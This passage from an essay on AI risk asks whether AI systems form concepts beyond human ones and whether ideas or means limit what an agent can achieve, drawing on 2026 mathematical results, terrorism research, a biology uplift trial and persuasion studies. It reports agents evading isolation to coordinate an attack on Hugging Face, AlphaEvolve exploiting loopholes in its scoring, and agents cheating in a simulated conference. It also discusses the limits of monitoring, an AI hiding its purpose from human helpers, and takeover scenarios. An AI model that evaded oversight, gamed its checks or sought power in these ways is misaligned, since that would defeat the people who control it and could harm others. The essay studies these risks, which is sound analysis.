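These directions accounted for at most about 10% of the variation in the model's activity. They also made up only 6–7% of the typical representation of a single concept, but that small part had far more influence than the rest on which concept the model reported. Swapping it put the new concept among the model's five most likely answers in 59% of trials, compared with 5% when the much larger remainder was swapped.

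The 90% figure measures variation in activity rather than the number of concepts, so it does not show that 90% of the model's thinking uses concepts foreign to people. Much of that 90% deals with grammar and bookkeeping. For example, the model tracked how many characters it had written so that it could break lines at the right width. No numbers appeared on the list of words while it did so, but they did when the researchers asked for the count. A character count is an ordinary human concept, even when the model holds it in a form it cannot report. Anthropic's *A global workspace in language models* (2026) compares this kind of processing to the way people adjust their posture without noticing.

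When Gurnee and colleagues suppressed the strongest word directions, the model could still classify text and answer simple factual questions, but it failed nearly all the questions that required an unspoken intermediate step. This suggests that language models do much of their flexible reasoning with concepts that have names. If so, a model might reason poorly with a concept that has no word, much as Pirahã speakers had trouble remembering exact quantities without number words. But the researchers mostly used questions whose intermediate steps they could name, so they would not have seen the model reasoning well with a concept that has no name.

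The method has the same bias as labelling features. It lists only single tokens, so even "prompt injection", a known type of attack on AI systems, shows up as two separate words. A concept that no human had named might appear as a strange mixture of words or not appear at all. Some lists made no sense to Gurnee and colleagues, who do not know whether these came from noise, concepts without short names or something they failed to recognise. Anyone who monitors a model by reading such lists would have the same difficulty.

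### How large the unlabelled part might be

The evidence suggests that AI models share many concepts with people but also contain representations that nobody has labelled. Models and people group familiar objects in similar ways, and the swap from "spider" to "ant" shows that a model can reason with a human concept as well as encode it. The results from retinal photographs suggest that some useful features in a network have no human name yet. But the unlabelled representations could be mostly bookkeeping, noise and familiar concepts in unfamiliar forms, and nobody has a good estimate of how much else there is.

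To test whether a model's representations go beyond human concepts, researchers would need to select features whether or not they can describe them, check that the model relies on those features, and then try to teach them to people, as Schut and colleagues did with chess.

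## What AI discoveries in mathematics and science show

Researchers who look inside a model may not recognise an idea that people lack. A published discovery is easier to judge, because experts can compare it with earlier work. In October 2025 an OpenAI manager announced that GPT-5 had solved ten open problems posed by the mathematician Paul Erdős. Thomas Bloom, who runs a website about these problems, replied that "open" on his site means only that he doesn't know of a solution. GPT-5 had found existing papers he had missed, The Decoder reported in *Leading OpenAI researcher announced a GPT-5 math breakthrough that never happened*.

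A new answer may come from a longer search than anyone had tried or from an unfamiliar combination of known ideas, so only a result that depends on a new concept would be evidence against the abstraction barrier.

### How AlphaEvolve searches

DeepMind's AlphaEvolve, released in 2025, improves computer programs by trial and error:

1. People supply a working program, mark the parts that may change and write a second program that scores each version.
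2. AlphaEvolve picks an earlier version and puts it in a prompt, along with other good versions and their scores.
3. A language model proposes changes to the code.
4. The scoring program runs the new version and measures how well it does.
5. AlphaEvolve stores the promising versions, keeping some variety among them, and returns to step 2.

AlphaEvolve's best-known result concerns multiplying matrices, which are grids of numbers. The textbook method for two 4-by-4 matrices takes 64 multiplications, but extra additions can replace some of them. For example, computing *ac*, *bd* and *ad* + *bc* normally takes four multiplications. But *ad* + *bc* equals (*a* + *b*)(*c* + *d*) − *ac* − *bd*, so three are enough. In 1969 Volker Strassen found a trick of this kind that reduces the 64 multiplications to 49. AlphaEvolve found one that needs 48 for matrices of complex numbers.

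The saving grows with the size of the matrix. A 1,024-by-1,024 matrix can be divided into a 4-by-4 grid of blocks, each block into a 4-by-4 grid of smaller blocks, and so on for five levels. The new method therefore needs about 255 million multiplications (48⁵), compared with about 282 million (49⁵) for Strassen's. Mathematicians had long known other methods that multiply 4-by-4 matrices with 48 or fewer multiplications, but those do not work on blocks.

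AlphaEvolve found the formulas indirectly, by rewriting a search program that DeepMind's researchers had given it. Changing the way it searched looks a little like transformational creativity, but Bundy's objection to Boden applies because people had chosen the problem, the mathematical form of the answer and how answers were scored. The result needed no new concept, and anyone can verify it by multiplying out the formulas. Other mathematicians soon found a method with 48 multiplications that avoids complex numbers.

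DeepMind also tried AlphaEvolve on more than 50 open problems in mathematics. It matched the best known answer on about 75% of them and improved on it in about 20%. The results of this kind of search can only be as good as the scoring, and when Terence Tao and colleagues tested AlphaEvolve on 67 problems later that year, they found that it often exploited loopholes in the scoring programs.

### A counterexample to Erdős

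In May 2026 OpenAI announced a solution to a famous Erdős problem that really was open. The task is to place *n* points on a flat surface so that as many pairs as possible are exactly one unit apart. Four points at the corners of a unit square give four such pairs. Squashing the square into a diamond whose short diagonal is also one unit long gives five. Erdős found that a suitably scaled grid gives somewhat more than *n* pairs when *n* is large, and that no arrangement can give more than about *n*^(3/2). He conjectured that no arrangement does much better than the grid, and OpenAI's model found a counterexample.

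*Remarks on the disproof of the unit distance conjecture* (Alon, Bloom and colleagues, 2026) presents a shorter and somewhat more general version of the proof, which the model had originally produced in a single attempt. Nine mathematicians checked, simplified and extended the argument, so people can evidently understand its ideas.

### Navier–Stokes

Engineers use the Navier–Stokes equations to calculate how liquids and gases flow. For about 90 years, nobody knew whether a smooth flow could break down, with its speed becoming infinite in a finite time. The question is one of the seven Millennium Prize Problems, each of which carries a $1 million prize from the Clay Mathematics Institute. OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem*, published on 8 September 2026, announces an unreleased model's proof that this can happen. In the proof, a smooth force sets a still fluid moving,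 and a vortex stretches and spirals inward, spinning faster as its core shrinks.

OpenAI used as many as 10,000 AI agents on the Navier-Stokes problem, which exchanged 2.7 million messages over 88 hours, according to The Pioneer's *OpenAI says its AI has solved the Navier-Stokes Millennium Prize problem* (2026). NPR's *AI solved one of math's hardest problems. Humanity learned nothing (so far)* (2026) estimated that the computing would have cost roughly $6–10 million at OpenAI's public prices. The mathematician Martin Hairer told NPR that everyone had expected Navier-Stokes to be the next Millennium problem solved.

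Tristan Buckmaster of New York University and Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, were already close to a solution. They had spent nearly a year on closely related problems, using AI tools that included OpenAI's Codex. Buckmaster believes that OpenAI knew more about their approach than it admitted. OpenAI says that neither its researchers nor its agents saw the pair's work before it became public, but that it cannot rule out that de-identified data from their use of its products helped improve its models. It therefore remains unclear how much of the approach came from people.

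There is better evidence that the proof is correct. OpenAI also published it in Lean, a programming language in which software checks every logical step, and the code passed. Hindustan Times' *OpenAI’s approach to mathematics does not add up* (2026) reports that in October a team led by Anders Hansen of the University of Cambridge showed that the Lean proof differs from the one in the accompanying paper. Hansen still thinks the code solves the problem, and OpenAI says its models may have found two proofs.

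Mathematicians have learned little from either version so far. James Maynard of the University of Oxford told NPR that it had been very difficult to get any human understanding from the proof. But that difficulty is weak evidence that the proof contains concepts foreign to people. Javier Gómez-Serrano of Brown University complained that the 166-page paper doesn't explain which parts are important and which are routine, and he thinks it could help the field after serious rewriting. Those are faults in how the paper is written, and Buckmaster admits his own rushed paper has some of them too.

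On 20 November Buckmaster and Alpöge claimed a stronger result, in which the fluid breaks down without any outside force. Hindustan Times' *With AI, scientists may solve their hardest problems* reported a few days later that nobody outside the team had confirmed the result and the pair had not yet released a numerical certificate that the proof depends on.

### The October manuscripts

On 6 October OpenAI published 722 mathematical manuscripts by an unreleased model, covering 372 groups of related results. Mint's *Why are mathematicians concerned about OpenAI’s AI solving problems* reports that OpenAI withdrew three the next day because of a sign error, and that it revised 14 others. In late November, Infobae's *OpenAI publica 700 trabajos matemáticos de IA entre errores y cuestionamientos* (2026) reported that about 42% of the main results had a Lean proof. Andrew Sutherland of the Massachusetts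 Institute of Technology expects most of the rest to be right or fixable, but with some errors, possibly serious.

Experts have closely studied one of the manuscripts, which concerns the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture about how evenly prime numbers are spread among the whole numbers. Bernhard Riemann showed in 1859 that their spread depends on where a formula called the zeta function equals zero. Each zero is a complex number, and the hypothesis states that the real part of every zero, apart from some well-understood ones, is exactly 1/2. The new result is weaker and shows that no zero has a real part above 7/8.

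The difference affects how well mathematicians can estimate the number of primes up to *x*. If the Riemann hypothesis is true, the best standard estimate is wrong by at most roughly the square root of *x*. The new result limits the error to roughly *x*^(7/8). When *x* is 10²⁴, these limits are around 10¹² and 10²¹ (ignoring slower-growing factors), compared with a total of about 1.8 × 10²² primes. Mathematicians had previously failed to prove a limit of this form with any power of *x* below 1.

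Quanta Magazine's *AI Proved the Quasi-Riemann Hypothesis. What Happens Now?* (2026) reported that mathematicians had long expected a proof of the hypothesis to need new concepts, but the AI's proof did not. Alexander Dunn of the Georgia Institute of Technology, whose techniques the model used, called it "a surprising synthesis of well-known ideas". In Boden's terms this is combinational creativity, but Jared Duker Lichtman of Stanford University still considered the proof AI's most significant achievement in mathematics up to then.

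The result also shows that experts can be wrong about which problems require new concepts. An AI system limited to human concepts might therefore go much further than the abstraction barrier seems to allow, because people have left many connections between those concepts unexplored.

### Effort and ideas in Yang–Mills theory

Physicists use Yang–Mills theory to describe three of the four fundamental forces. Another Millennium problem is to prove that the theory is mathematically sound and that it has a "mass gap", meaning that it predicts no massless particles. OpenAI announced a proof of the first part in October. On 10 November, five physicists whom the company had asked to assess the proof said they were satisfied. They had checked that the Lean proof addressed the right problem, but said they did not claim to fully understand the 1,147-page version in ordinary language, which OpenAI had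 not released.

The proof builds on techniques Tadeusz Balaban developed in the 1980s, according to Mint's *AI has proved that a theory underpinning fundamental physics is trustworthy*. Edward Witten, who helped write the official statement of the problem, said that ten people like Balaban could have finished the proof by the 1990s. In his view, the AI mainly supplied effort that people had not been able to spare. He thinks a proof of the mass gap is probably far off because nobody has done comparable groundwork for it.

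If Witten is right, solving the mass gap problem would be a much better test for new concepts than the existing proof is. But experts have been poor at predicting what AI can do in mathematics. Superforecasters had given only a 10% chance that another Millennium problem would be solved by the end of 2026, according to Understanding AI's *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math’s most famous problem*.

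Genewein and colleagues list other claimed results from 2026, including a Lean proof of the Aaronson–Ambainis conjecture, which concerns how much quantum computers can speed up certain calculations. The claims cover many fields, but a formal proof alone does not show whether its main idea is new.

### The Riemann hypothesis

Anthropic's Claude contributed to two results on the Riemann hypothesis in 2026. The first came mainly from a long search. Claude was asked to prove the hypothesis and failed, but it improved a known result on the share of zeros that have the real part the hypothesis predicts. Scientific American reported in August that Claude tried 650 ideas that did not work and delegated the checking to 60 other agents. Maynard said that even on a very optimistic view, the approaches behind this result offered no path to proving the hypothesis.

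The second result came on 20 November, when Alpöge announced that he and Claude had proved the whole hypothesis, along with a more general version. He published about 17 million lines of Lean code instead of a conventional paper.

Rubinstein (2026), in *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis*, ran four machine checks on the code, one of them with an independently written checker, and found no errors. Yates (2026), in *The fallout from the proof of the Riemann hypothesis*, reports that other checks confirmed that the code states the problem correctly. This is strong evidence that the hypothesis is true.

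Alpöge describes the proof as a descendant of one by Sergei Stepanov, who solved a similar problem in 1969 in a simpler setting. Stepanov's method counts points using the zeros of a polynomial. A polynomial of degree 100 has at most 100 zeros, and a zero counts ten times if the polynomial and its first nine derivatives are all zero there. If Stepanov could build a polynomial of degree 100 with a tenfold zero at every point he wanted to count, there could be at most ten such points.

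Whole numbers have no obvious derivative, so the method does not carry over directly. Alpöge and Claude replaced the repeated zeros with a long chain of transformations called theta lifts. Alpöge says he directed the work towards combining two ideas from a simplified version of the problem, one of which was already new, and that Claude then far outpaced him. For a sum over the first *X* whole numbers, Claude proposed a chain of about √*X* transformations, or 1,000 for a million numbers.

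This may be more than a combination of known ideas. Tao had said in March that proving the Riemann hypothesis would probably take either a new type of mathematics or a new connection between separate areas. Alpöge's account best fits a new connection, but his substitute for derivatives could be a new concept if it works on other problems. It is too early to tell. Alpöge says he is not yet an expert in the parts Claude worked out, and that his summary of them might make no sense. Rubinstein's 265-page guide to the proof relies on 13 statements it does not prove outright.

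The hypothetical mathematician who checked one line of a proof a minute for 2,000 hours a year would need about 140 years to check Alpöge's code. *Claude AI-led proof may have finally unlocked 167-year-old math riddle* (Datta, 2026) reports that a team has since cut the code to about 76,000 lines, which she could check in less than eight months. Most of the original length was evidently not essential, and Alpöge expects people to simplify the argument much further.

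For now, mathematicians know that the hypothesis is true but not why. Frank Calegari of the University of Chicago wrote, "Now the work on RH can begin." Maynard said that mathematicians had really wanted to know the reason.

The mathematician Alessandro Maria Masullo may have come close to proving the Riemann hypothesis by himself. Hours after Alpöge's announcement, a colleague released Masullo's 900-page draft proof, which was written without AI and has gaps. If Masullo can fill them, this will be another of the many cases of simultaneous discovery, and it will be harder to argue that the proof required a mind unlike ours.

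### Claims from the laboratory

Experimental science has no equivalent of Lean, so it takes longer to establish whether a claim is true and who deserves credit. In September 2026 Reuters reported Anthropic's claim that Claude had helped discover a new enzyme system. A research group in Copenhagen told The New York Times that it had studied the system for four years and shared its findings with Claude. If that account is right, Claude may have contributed a useful step, but it did not discover the system from general knowledge alone. As with Navier–Stokes, judging the AI's contribution requires a record of what people had told it.

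Google's AI co-scientist proposed a hypothesis that researchers then tested in the laboratory. The system uses agents based on a language model to suggest hypotheses, criticise them and rank them in a tournament of pairwise comparisons. The researchers asked it for existing compounds that might treat acute myeloid leukaemia, a blood cancer. One suggestion was KIRA6, which blocks a protein that helps cells cope with stress. In the laboratory tests, KIRA6 reduced the survival of leukaemia cells.

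Biologists had already described the compound, the protein and the disease, so only the combination was new, and the test gives no sign of a new concept. Many compounds that kill cancer cells in a dish later fail in patients, so the test is only early evidence for the hypothesis.

### How selection affects the record

The published discoveries are not a fair sample of what AI can do. OpenAI gave its model roughly 4,000 problems and published the manuscripts it considered significant enough, according to IBTimes Australia's *OpenAI Releases 722 AI-Written Math Papers Claiming Hundreds of Breakthroughs*. Sutherland wants the company to also publish the problems its model failed to solve. Those problems could show whether the model tends to fail where experts think a new concept is needed.

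People also chose most of the famous problems. A problem can become famous only if mathematicians can state it in concepts they already have, and many such problems may have solutions that use those concepts. A new concept might be more useful for asking a question that nobody has thought of. Several mathematicians suspect that this has already happened on a small scale. Some of the questions in the manuscripts were very specific or went against what experts believed, and these mathematicians suggest that the model, rather than anyone at OpenAI, came up with them. OpenAI did not respond when Scientific American asked about this, and it has not published the prompts.

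Quick automatic checking gives machines an advantage in mathematics, as it does in games, but it cannot show whether a new definition is worth having. Mathematicians often find that out only after using the definition for years. If developers reward models for answers that pass these checks, the models may get much better at search and combination without getting better at forming concepts. New concepts in medicine or economics could also be missing from the record of AI discoveries, because nobody can check them quickly.

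### What transformational creativity would look like

AI discoveries can be compared with Évariste Galois's work on equations. Mathematicians had formulas for solving equations up to the fourth power of *x*, and for centuries they looked for one that covered the fifth. Niels Henrik Abel proved in 1824 that no general formula of that kind exists. A few years later, Galois studied the symmetries among equations' solutions and used them to explain which equations such formulas can solve. His work answered an old question and also let people ask new ones. His idea became the concept of a group, which mathematicians and scientists now use to classify crystals and particles.

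A clear case from AI would have the same features. The central concept would be missing from the system's training data and from anything people told it, which researchers could check more easily with a model that has an early cutoff date. The concept would have to be more than shorthand for existing ones and help with problems other than the one that produced it. Records of the work would have to show that the AI formed it. If people can learn the concept, the best test would be whether they start using it in their own work.

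No published result clearly meets this standard. AlphaEvolve found its matrix method by searching within a form that people had chosen, and Dunn described the proof of the weaker Riemann result as a synthesis. Mathematicians do not yet understand the Navier–Stokes proof well enough to say what it contains.

The proof of the full Riemann hypothesis is the best candidate for a new concept from AI. Hector Pasten of the Pontifical Catholic University of Chile said that a correct and understood proof would complete a partial dictionary between branches of mathematics, "something like a Rosetta Stone", according to IBTimes Australia's *Anthropic Mathematician Claims Claude Helped Prove Riemann Hypothesis*. Such a dictionary would be a new connection between existing branches, but it might not bring a new concept with it. Even if it did, historians would have to go through the pair's working records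 to find out whose idea it was, because Alpöge chose the approach and Claude supplied many of the steps.

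## How resources, skills and organisation limit what ideas achieve

Once a mathematician has a correct proof, little remains except explaining it to others. Carrying out most other ideas requires materials, the skill to use them and people who will help. On the means view, agents lack these far more often than they lack ideas. Some of the evidence comes from people who had enormous aims and failed to achieve them.

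### Terrorist groups with enormous aims

Kallenborn and Ackerman use three measures to compare ways terrorists might destroy humanity or civilisation. *Motivation* is how specifically they must want that result. *Capability* is the resources, technical knowledge and organisation they would need. *Contingency* is how much their success would depend on circumstances, such as a political crisis at the right moment.

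A plan that needs little capability usually depends heavily on luck. In 1914 a handful of conspirators killed the heir to the Austrian throne, and within weeks the great powers were at war. But the conspirators could not have counted on the decisions governments made in between. Relying less on luck takes far more capability, and no terrorist group has come close to having enough.

Kallenborn and Ackerman think that, among eight billion people, at least a few almost certainly want to end humanity. But one person can do much less than a group, and the members of a group usually have to share its aim. Few ideologies could unite people around human extinction, so most people who want it would struggle to find collaborators.

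The Japanese religious movement Aum Shinrikyo was less limited by resources and skills than most groups. It had thousands of members, some of them trained scientists, and a great deal of money. Its leader, Shoko Asahara, wanted to bring about an apocalyptic war, and the group sought chemical, biological and nuclear weapons and a device for causing earthquakes. In 1995 its members attacked the Tokyo subway with the nerve agent sarin, killing 13 people and injuring thousands, but the attack did not lead to the war Asahara wanted.

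Aum clearly had ambition and exotic ideas, such as an earthquake machine, but it did not know how to build one. Whether it lacked ideas or means depends on whether technical knowledge counts as ideas. Kallenborn and Ackerman count it as part of capability. They also say that a small group could destroy humanity only with "a tremendous amount of asymmetric leverage", which they assume would come from advanced scientific or social understanding. A superintelligence would presumably have that understanding. The finding that ambition has far exceeded capability is therefore good evidence that wanting something is not enough, but weaker evidence that better ideas would not help.

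The record also contains only plans that somebody thought of. Kallenborn and Ackerman warn that failed attempts may be a poor guide to a successful one, and that technologies nobody has yet envisioned could make other methods possible.

### Adapting and inventing

Terrorist groups mostly use methods that already work. CSIS's *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Terrorism*, a 2026 brief from a Washington research institute, attributes this to the risk that a failed new method will expose a group's members and waste money the group cannot replace. Guns and several types of bomb accounted for more than 80% of terrorist attacks in the past decade. When groups do change, they usually adopt technology that anyone can buy or use. The Islamic State, for example, used ordinary social media platforms more effectively than most governments did at the time.

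CSIS expects the same pattern with AI. It predicts that AI will make less skilled attackers modestly more competent rather than cause a large increase in sophisticated attacks, because AI does not supply trust, money or experience under pressure. But it says AI also lets small groups do work that used to take more people and expertise, so some of the limits are already weakening.

These groups may never have looked for better ideas, much as Luchins's students kept using a method that worked. Their conservatism therefore does not show that they had better ideas and lacked the means to use them. An AI system that could test plans in a simulation would lose less when a plan failed and might experiment more. But a system that expected people to shut it down after one failed attempt would have good reason to be cautious.

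The attacks of 11 September 2001 are the usual counterexample. The attackers combined two established methods, hijacking and suicide attacks, in a way nobody had before. In 2004 the official US commission on the attacks listed imagination first among the government's failures, followed by policy, capabilities and management.

The commission was describing the defenders, who had not taken the possibility seriously enough. In Boden's terms, the attackers' idea was combinational, and anyone could have understood it. Yet it allowed 19 hijackers to do far more damage than groups of that size had done before. In a contest, even a familiar kind of idea can make up for limited means if the other side has not prepared for it. But the attackers also needed money, training and a long period of preparation.

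### A laboratory trial with novices

The effects of ideas and skills are hard to separate in historical cases, because terrorist groups' skills are not randomly assigned. Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) came closer to separating them with an experiment, reported in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*. They gave 153 people with little laboratory experience five tasks that together model the process of making a virus from a known genetic sequence. The participants had a fully equipped laboratory and up to 39 four-hour sessions. The researchers told them what to achieve but not how.

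Hong and colleagues gave 77 randomly chosen participants access to the internet and the leading AI models of the time, with the developers' safety filters turned off. The other 76 had only the internet. Four people with AI (5.2%) and five without it (6.6%) completed the three core tasks, which was the study's main measure.

These numbers are too small to show whether AI helped. The AI group's success rate was 0.79 times the other group's, with a 95% confidence interval of 0.24 to 2.62. AI could plausibly have cut the success rate by about three-quarters or raised it to more than 2.5 times the other group's. The researchers had designed the trial assuming that 40.4% of the AI group and 18.8% of the other group would succeed. At the success rates they found, the trial had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success.

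Other measures suggest a modest benefit. In the AI group, 68.8% succeeded at growing cells, compared with 55.3% of the others, a difference that narrowly missed statistical significance. More of the AI group also reached 21 of the 22 steps the researchers tracked. In an analysis not planned in advance, the researchers combined all the tasks and estimated that AI made success on a typical task 1.4 times as likely, with a plausible range of 0.74 to 2.62.

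The low success rate in both groups is more informative about the means view. All 153 people had a clear aim, the materials and plenty of written advice, yet only nine completed the core tasks. Some of the others dropped out or missed sessions, and the researchers counted them as failures. Both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single AI model, perhaps because some laboratory skills are easier to learn by watching than by reading.

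AI has changed a good deal since the trial, and Hong and colleagues warn against treating their result as an estimate of the worst case. Models in mid-2025 often gave participants the wrong genetic sequences or recommended the wrong materials, and newer models may make fewer such mistakes. The participants were also novices, who could not easily recognise a bad answer, and an experienced biologist might gain much more from the same model. But the trial was easier than real life in some ways, because participants did not have to obtain the materials or set up a laboratory.

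### Individual intelligence and accumulated culture

People who expect superintelligence to be extremely powerful often compare humans with chimpanzees. Humans are more intelligent than chimpanzees and largely control what happens to them, so on this argument a system that much more intelligent than us would have similar control over us. Eliezer Yudkowsky made the comparison in a 2017 reply to the AI researcher François Chollet. *Humans, chimpanzees and other animals* finds the comparison fairly compelling but objects that it is only one case, and asks how other pairs of species with different levels of intelligence compare.

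The writer David Chapman, a former AI researcher, argues in *Better without AI* that humans were no more powerful than chimpanzees for hundreds of thousands of years. Technologies that gave people much more power began to accumulate only in the past few thousand years. Human brains changed too little in that time to explain the difference, so Chapman attributes it to cultural evolution. He concludes that nobody knows much about what intelligence contributes to science and technology.

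Chapman understates what early humans could do. They had fire and spears long before farms, and spread to Australia tens of thousands of years ago. But his main point is sound. A person born today has roughly the same brain as someone born 20,000 years ago, but can fly across an ocean because other people worked out how to build aircraft.

Culture also depends on what individual minds can do. Human brains have about three times the mass of chimpanzee brains, and humans evolved language and a strong tendency to teach. Chimpanzees learn from one another too, but they have not built up anything like human technology. A small improvement in the ability to learn from others could therefore have large effects many generations later. This fits Chapman's history and suggests that intelligence may be most powerful when it improves how a group accumulates knowledge.

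Genewein and colleagues expect AI systems to pass on knowledge much faster than people can. A scientist has to compress what she has learned into words, and her readers have to reconstruct it. Identical copies of a neural network can instead share the changes that training makes to their parameters, so each can benefit from what the others have experienced. A developer could also train one specialist on many lifetimes of recorded experience, then run as many copies as needed. Today's models already start with much of what people have written down, so they do not have to repeat thousands of years of cultural evolution.

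Some of this shared experience may mislead them. Suppose doctors give a strong drug only to patients who look very ill, but do not record how the patients looked. A system that learns from the records will find that patients who took the drug died more often, and may conclude that the drug is dangerous. Genewein and colleagues note that a learner that watches someone else's decisions can lack the causal information it needs, however many records it has.

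Culture also grew because people tried things out in the world. They kept the boats that floated, and copying a design a billion times gives no new information about whether it floats. Faster sharing would spread each result sooner, but someone or something would still have to obtain it.

### Copying and cheaper thinking

AI can relieve a shortage of skilled labour more directly than it can relieve other shortages. A specialist takes years to train and can work on only one problem at a time. A developer can run many copies of a trained AI system, and can pause and restart each copy. Genewein and colleagues expect more computing power to increase this advantage, along with a machine's speed and working memory.

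Finding ideas can itself take more and more resources. Nicholas Bloom and colleagues estimated in 2020 that keeping computer chips improving at the same rate took about 18 times as many researchers as in the 1970s. Training 18 times as many people would take decades. But Genewein and colleagues think a company could run about 20 times as many copies of an AI researcher within hours if it moved computers from other work, or within weeks if it had to install new ones.

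They estimate that computing power, adjusted for better algorithms, grows about tenfold a year. At that rate, an 18-fold increase takes about 15 months. They also estimate that the cost of a fixed amount of AI work falls at least fourfold a year. OpenAI's work on the Navier–Stokes problem would have cost roughly $6–10 million at public prices in 2026. If the cost fell fourfold a year for five more years, the same work would cost about a thousandth as much, or $6,000–10,000.

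These are extrapolations, and the trends could slow. Copying a system is nearly free, but running each copy takes chips and electricity, so copies compete for the same resources. More advanced systems may also need much more computing. And if prices fall for everyone, an agent in a contest gains less than you would expect from the figures, because its rivals can afford more thinking too.

### Coordination among agents

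AI agents can organise themselves on a considerable scale without anyone arranging it, whereas a large group of people needs managers, meetings and some reason to cooperate. In July 2026 about 1,200 OpenAI agents exchanged around 70,000 messages and files on an unauthorised message board, although the company had tried to keep them isolated. About 700 of them then took part in an attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. TechCentral.ie's *Hundreds of agents went rogue in lead up to Hugging Face breach* reports these figures from a review by METR and Redwood Research, two organisations that study AI risks.

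A terrorist group trying to assemble 700 people would have to find people who share its aim and keep them from informing on it, a problem Kallenborn and Ackerman describe. Copies of one AI system start with much the same dispositions, so recruitment may hardly be a problem. But the numbers measure how many agents communicated and took part, not how much each contributed, so 70 agents might have achieved the same result as 700.

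Copies do not always cooperate either. Genewein and colleagues describe an experiment by Paglieri and colleagues (2026) in which AI agents had to prove harder and harder mathematical conjectures at a simulated conference. One agent found a bug that let it replace a problem with a trivial one, and the trick spread quickly to other agents. Some agents objected to the cheating, tried to alert the organisers and finally staged a boycott, but they could not stop the cheaters because they had no power to punish them.

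How much a larger group helps also depends on the task. Rewriting a long computer program in another language divides easily into parts, and Genewein and colleagues cite a case in which AI converted about 500,000 lines in under two weeks. Extra workers help much less with a problem in which every step depends on the previous one. One of the main uncertainties about superintelligence, according to Genewein and colleagues, is which tasks large groups of AI systems can divide up.

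### Persuasion

An agent that cannot do something itself may be able to persuade someone else to do it. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) compared AI with several groups of human persuaders in 18,978 typed conversations. In the first study, participants in Britain rated their agreement with a policy from 0 to 100, discussed it with a person or an AI system that tried to persuade them, and then rated their agreement again.

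The human persuaders included 56 elite competitive debaters, four of them world champions. They chose the policies, spent about eight hours on paid research and competed for prizes of up to £1,000. They raised agreement by 8.3 points relative to a chat about an unrelated subject, while the AI systems raised it by about 12.9.

Hackenburg and colleagues then coached 43 of the debaters, who could read the AI's instructions, practise against it and see what it would have written at any stage of their own earlier conversations. Coaching improved their results by only one point, which could have been chance.

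The debaters were held back mostly by how quickly they could write. In the first study, they took about 95 seconds to write a reply of about 54 words, while the AI wrote 294 words almost instantly. When the researchers limited the AI to replies of similar length and speed, its advantage over the coached debaters disappeared. The AI seems to have persuaded people by giving them more information in the same conversation, rather than through any technique the debaters lacked. The researchers changed reply length and response time together, so the experiment does not show which mattered more.

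This is unusually direct evidence that a system can outperform experts through greater means, without better ideas. It is more limited as evidence about power over people, partly because the conversations were typed, and in speech a long answer might bore the listener. Changing someone's opinion of a policy by a few points is also much easier than getting an engineer to break her employer's rules. In another of the studies, however, people gave real money, and AI was more than three times as effective as professional canvassers at raising donations. The charity was Save the Children, which is well known and which many people would already have been willing to support.

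### Waiting for experiments

Faster thinking helps only with the part of a task that consists of thinking. If thinking takes up a fraction *f* of the time and becomes *s* times faster, the whole task becomes faster by a factor of

1 / ((1 − *f*) + *f*/*s*)

Speeding up one part of a process can save no more time than that part takes, a limit engineers know as Amdahl's law. Suppose a research project takes 100 days, of which the scientists spend 60 thinking and 40 waiting for experiments. A system that thinks 1,000 times faster would finish in slightly more than 40 days, only about 2.5 times faster overall. A system that thinks a million times faster than the scientists would save less than two more hours.

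Better ideas can help more than extra speed at this point. If the system chose its experiments so well that it needed only 10 days of them, it would finish the project about ten times faster than the scientists. It could also run several experiments at once if it had enough equipment and none depended on another's results. Accurate simulations could replace some experiments, but only where people or machines already understood the subject well enough to build them.

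Genewein and colleagues use the term "Embodied Bottleneck" for the need to check new concepts against physical reality. Chemical reactions take time, heavy objects are slow to move, and nobody can simulate a new organism precisely. A medical trial that measures how many patients survive for five years takes at least five years. Researchers can sometimes use an earlier sign, such as whether a tumour shrinks, but they first have to establish that the sign predicts survival. Pausing a digital system during the wait saves electricity but does not bring the result any sooner.

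This delay affects new concepts more than new combinations of familiar ones. An engineer who combines two well-understood parts can often calculate what will happen, but someone who proposes a new force has no established theory to calculate from and has to test the idea by observation or experiment. If a superintelligence formed concepts very unlike ours, it might therefore need more experiments to find out which were useful.

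### Materials and dependence on people

AI systems need computers, which depend on a long chain of mines, factories and power stations. Genewein and colleagues list chips, energy, suitable sites for data centres and rare earth metals among the things that could run short. Even with enough chips, moving data between thousands of them can take longer than the calculations. A superintelligence could improve the designs, but it would have to build the first improved factory with existing machines.

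An advanced AI would also have to rely on people for most physical work, such as installing and repairing computers, handling laboratory samples and driving lorries, until robots could do it. Unlike members of an apocalyptic group, these people would not need to share the AI's aims, because a supplier usually needs only an order and payment. Dependence on people would therefore limit an AI less if its requests looked ordinary than if its purpose were obvious.

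People can also refuse to cooperate. Genewein and colleagues think that accidents or public opposition could lead governments to slow AI development, though economic and military rivalry might discourage them from doing so. Refusal works better when people know what they are being asked to help with and when few others could take their place.

Mathematics and physics would limit what even an agent with unlimited materials and willing helpers could predict and compute. Most other shortages are matters of degree and vary greatly between tasks.

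## What each answer implies for the scope of AI risk

An AI system that thought only in human concepts could still do enormous harm if it had plenty of money, computers and helpers, while one with concepts that people lack might do very little without those resources. Anyone preparing for AI risk therefore has to consider a system's ideas and means together, and the table below covers both. A system's ideas count as bounded if it uses only concepts that people already hold. Its means count as abundant if it can get enough materials, skilled labour and cooperation to carry out large plans against opposition.

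| | Means scarce | Means abundant |
|---|---|---|
| **Ideas bounded by human concepts** | Fraud, hacking, accidents and help for human attackers. People could list most of these in advance. Ordinary security, control of dangerous materials and an off switch would mostly work. | The same harms on a much larger scale, and a seizure of power by familiar methods such as bribery, propaganda and force. People could list the methods but might respond too slowly. Safeguards would have to limit what systems can access and how many copies run, and some would have to work at machine speed. |
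| **Ideas not bounded by human concepts** | Unfamiliar tricks that need little equipment, such as a new way to break codes. People could not list the tricks, but they could list many of the things a trick would need. Limits on access and resources would work until a trick got round them. | All of the other dangers, plus weapons and strategies that nobody has thought of. People could not list these. The most reliable safeguards would come earlier, such as not building the system or establishing what it aims at first. |

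A system can move from one cell to another, because a good enough idea can reduce the means a plan requires. If people could learn the unfamiliar concepts, they might understand a new danger after seeing it once, provided they survived it. Otherwise, they would see the effects but never understand the cause.

### Strategies nobody can foresee

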